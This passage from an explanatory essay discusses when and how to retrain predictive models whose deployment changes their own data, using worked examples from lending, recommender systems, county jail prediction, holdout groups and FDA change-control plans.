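To reduce this problem, Valdrighi and colleagues estimate a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and train the model against a worst case within those ranges. They base each range on similar people who did get loans. If the repayment rate changes by at most 15 percentage points for each unit of difference between applicants, and borrowers one unit away repay 70% of the time, the rejected applicant's chance is between 55% and 85%.

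Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method over 400 rounds of retraining in a simulated lending market. It stayed closer than any rival to the model the bank would have reached with data on all applicants. Reusing data from earlier rounds made almost no difference, because those rounds also lacked data on rejected applicants. But using the method requires knowing how quickly the repayment rate can change, which a bank can't determine from people it accepted using a fixed cut-off. In one experiment, they estimated this from a small group of applicants accepted at random. This resembles a holdout, since the bank has to ignore its model for a few people to check the model.

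### When to retrain

The three targets suggest different rules for retraining. A maximiser retrains whenever it finds a better model, a satisficer retrains when the current model falls below the threshold, and a team that wants an improvement retrains when the model no longer beats the baseline. Many teams could also follow a fixed schedule.

Suppose a recommender starts at 24 valued minutes per visit and loses 0.1 minutes each month through drift. Retraining restores it to 24, and the service needs at least 22. If the service can find a better model every month, an optimising target means retraining monthly.

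| Rule | Retrainings in five years | Average minutes | Lowest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever a better model is available | 59 | 23.95 | 23.9 |
| Every six months | 9 | 23.7 | 23.4 |
| When the score reaches 22 | 2 | 23.0 | 22.0 |

Retraining monthly instead of every six months gains a quarter of a minute per visit but requires 50 more releases. Any of these could introduce a fault or perform worse than the model it replaced. The service would also compare models on data that the current model has influenced, which can favour the wrong one.

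A fixed schedule lets the service plan its staff and holdouts in advance, but it doesn't adjust to events. If a rival launches in month seven and the score drops to 21, the service won't respond until month twelve. Retraining more often also requires more people in holdouts in total. If the 100,000 patients in the earlier example are five years' worth, retraining once requires a holdout of 10,000, while retraining every year would require about 4,500 each time, or more than 22,000 altogether.

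The threshold rule needs the fewest releases, but it only works if the team notices in time that the model has fallen below the threshold. A large video service can measure its average within days. A county that predicts who will go to jail within a year has to wait a year for each result. Suppose that 56% of the people on the county's list would at first go to jail, and that this share falls by 5 percentage points a year. It drops below a 50% threshold after about 14 months, but the county has to wait another year for the results of the people listed then.

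| The county retrains when | Results that lead it to act | Time of retraining | True rate by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is no longer 95% confident that the rate is above 50% | 53.5% in year 1 | End of year 2 | 46% |
| The measured rate is below 50% | 48.5% in year 2 | End of year 3 | 41% |
| It is 95% confident that the rate is below 50% | 43.5% in year 3 | End of year 4 | 36% |

Requiring proof of failure rather than proof of success delays the response by two years. However, in more than one year out of five, the strictest rule would trigger retraining for a model that stayed at 56%. These false alarms may be acceptable if retraining is cheap and the new model has to pass its own tests.

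An accuracy threshold also causes a problem when the visits work. If they prevent a tenth of the jail bookings, a list that is 56% correct will appear to be only 50.4% correct, and the county might replace the model because the visits it guided had helped people. A fall in bookings for unrelated reasons could have the same effect.

Comparing outcomes with those of a holdout avoids both problems, because outreach lowers bookings only in the group that gets it, while a general fall affects both groups. But the holdout must be large enough to show whether the model is helping. With 10,000 patients in the health service's holdout, the estimated benefit of 0.9 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 0.45 points. With only 1,000, the margin would be about 1.4 points, which is larger than the estimated benefit. The recommender service should also keep its threshold as a second trigger,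 since a model can beat the baseline and still fall short of 22 minutes.

How engineers retrain a model may matter more than when. In one of Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' simulations, a gradually changing population did worse over time under a fixed model. Retraining on data that the model had influenced greatly increased the harm, while retraining on holdouts kept it low. Frequent retraining is therefore not a safe default if each new model learns from data that the previous one influenced.

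### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical AI as devices, and their makers normally need its permission before making a significant change. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise certain changes in advance, when it reviews the device. The plan must describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For the readmission model, the maker might propose to retrain it every year with the same inputs, and specify the source of the training data and the tests each new version must pass.

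The plan therefore works like a threshold that the regulator and the maker agree on in advance, and it is only as good as the measure they choose. Van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that the monitoring in the FDA's guiding principles seems to focus mostly on predictive performance, and that the European Medicines Agency recommends monitoring only predictive performance. If a plan required an AUC of at least 0.65, the harmful radiotherapy model would pass with its post-release score of 0.71, while the model for the helpful follow-up calls would fail with 0.60.

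Their preprint suggests that regulators may sometimes need to require monitoring of treatment decisions and patients' outcomes as well. Simply comparing outcomes before and after release could make a general trend look like an effect of the model, so a plan could also specify a holdout, the outcome to compare and the smallest acceptable benefit.

Liley and colleagues called a 2019 FDA proposal potentially seriously flawed because it allowed updates despite the bias that updating can introduce. When they wrote, European Union countries treated an updated score as a new tool. This approach slows each update but requires a separate evaluation, which could detect the bias if it used a holdout.

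### Whether evaluation can keep up

One objection to all such tests is that they lead to an infinite regress. If a release invalidates the evaluation that came before it, a new evaluation may lead to another release, which would invalidate the new evaluation too.

De Unánue and Sobrino grant the technical point but think that their remedy, continuous oversight with the power to revise the objective, resolves it in practice. On this view, certifying a model once, before release, isn't enough. They compare the problem to what anyone regulating a complex system normally faces, and draw on Stafford Beer, who applied cybernetics to management and wanted organisations to have a direct channel for signalling that something had gone wrong.

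Continuous oversight works well when results arrive faster than the environment changes and the organisation can undo its mistakes. A video service may meet both conditions, but the county in the last example could be acting on results that are two years out of date. The other part of their reply, looking for performatively stable models, doesn't help the patient whose score is stable at 30% but whose risk without treatment is much higher.

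A holdout strengthens their reply because it measures the model's effect while the model is in use, so nobody has to predict how the release will change the world. But the regress returns if the model also affects people in the holdout. For example, drivers who don't use a navigation app still get stuck in the traffic it redirects. Comparing whole cities could solve this for traffic, but not for a video platform whose creators make the same clips for viewers everywhere.

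Teams need to be able to revise the objective, or YouTube might still be ranking videos by views. But a team whose model fails could lower the threshold until it passes, and a system that influences people may change the standards of those who oversee it. Both are easier to detect if someone outside the team approves any new objective and the organisation keeps reporting results under the old one for some time.

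The FDA's plans are stricter because they only allow changes that keep the device within its intended use. This prevents a maker from quietly changing what the device is for, but it also means a hospital can't rely on routine updates if it discovers that the original goal was wrong. Engineers could retrain freely within agreed limits, while any change to the objective would go through a slower review that includes the people the model affects.
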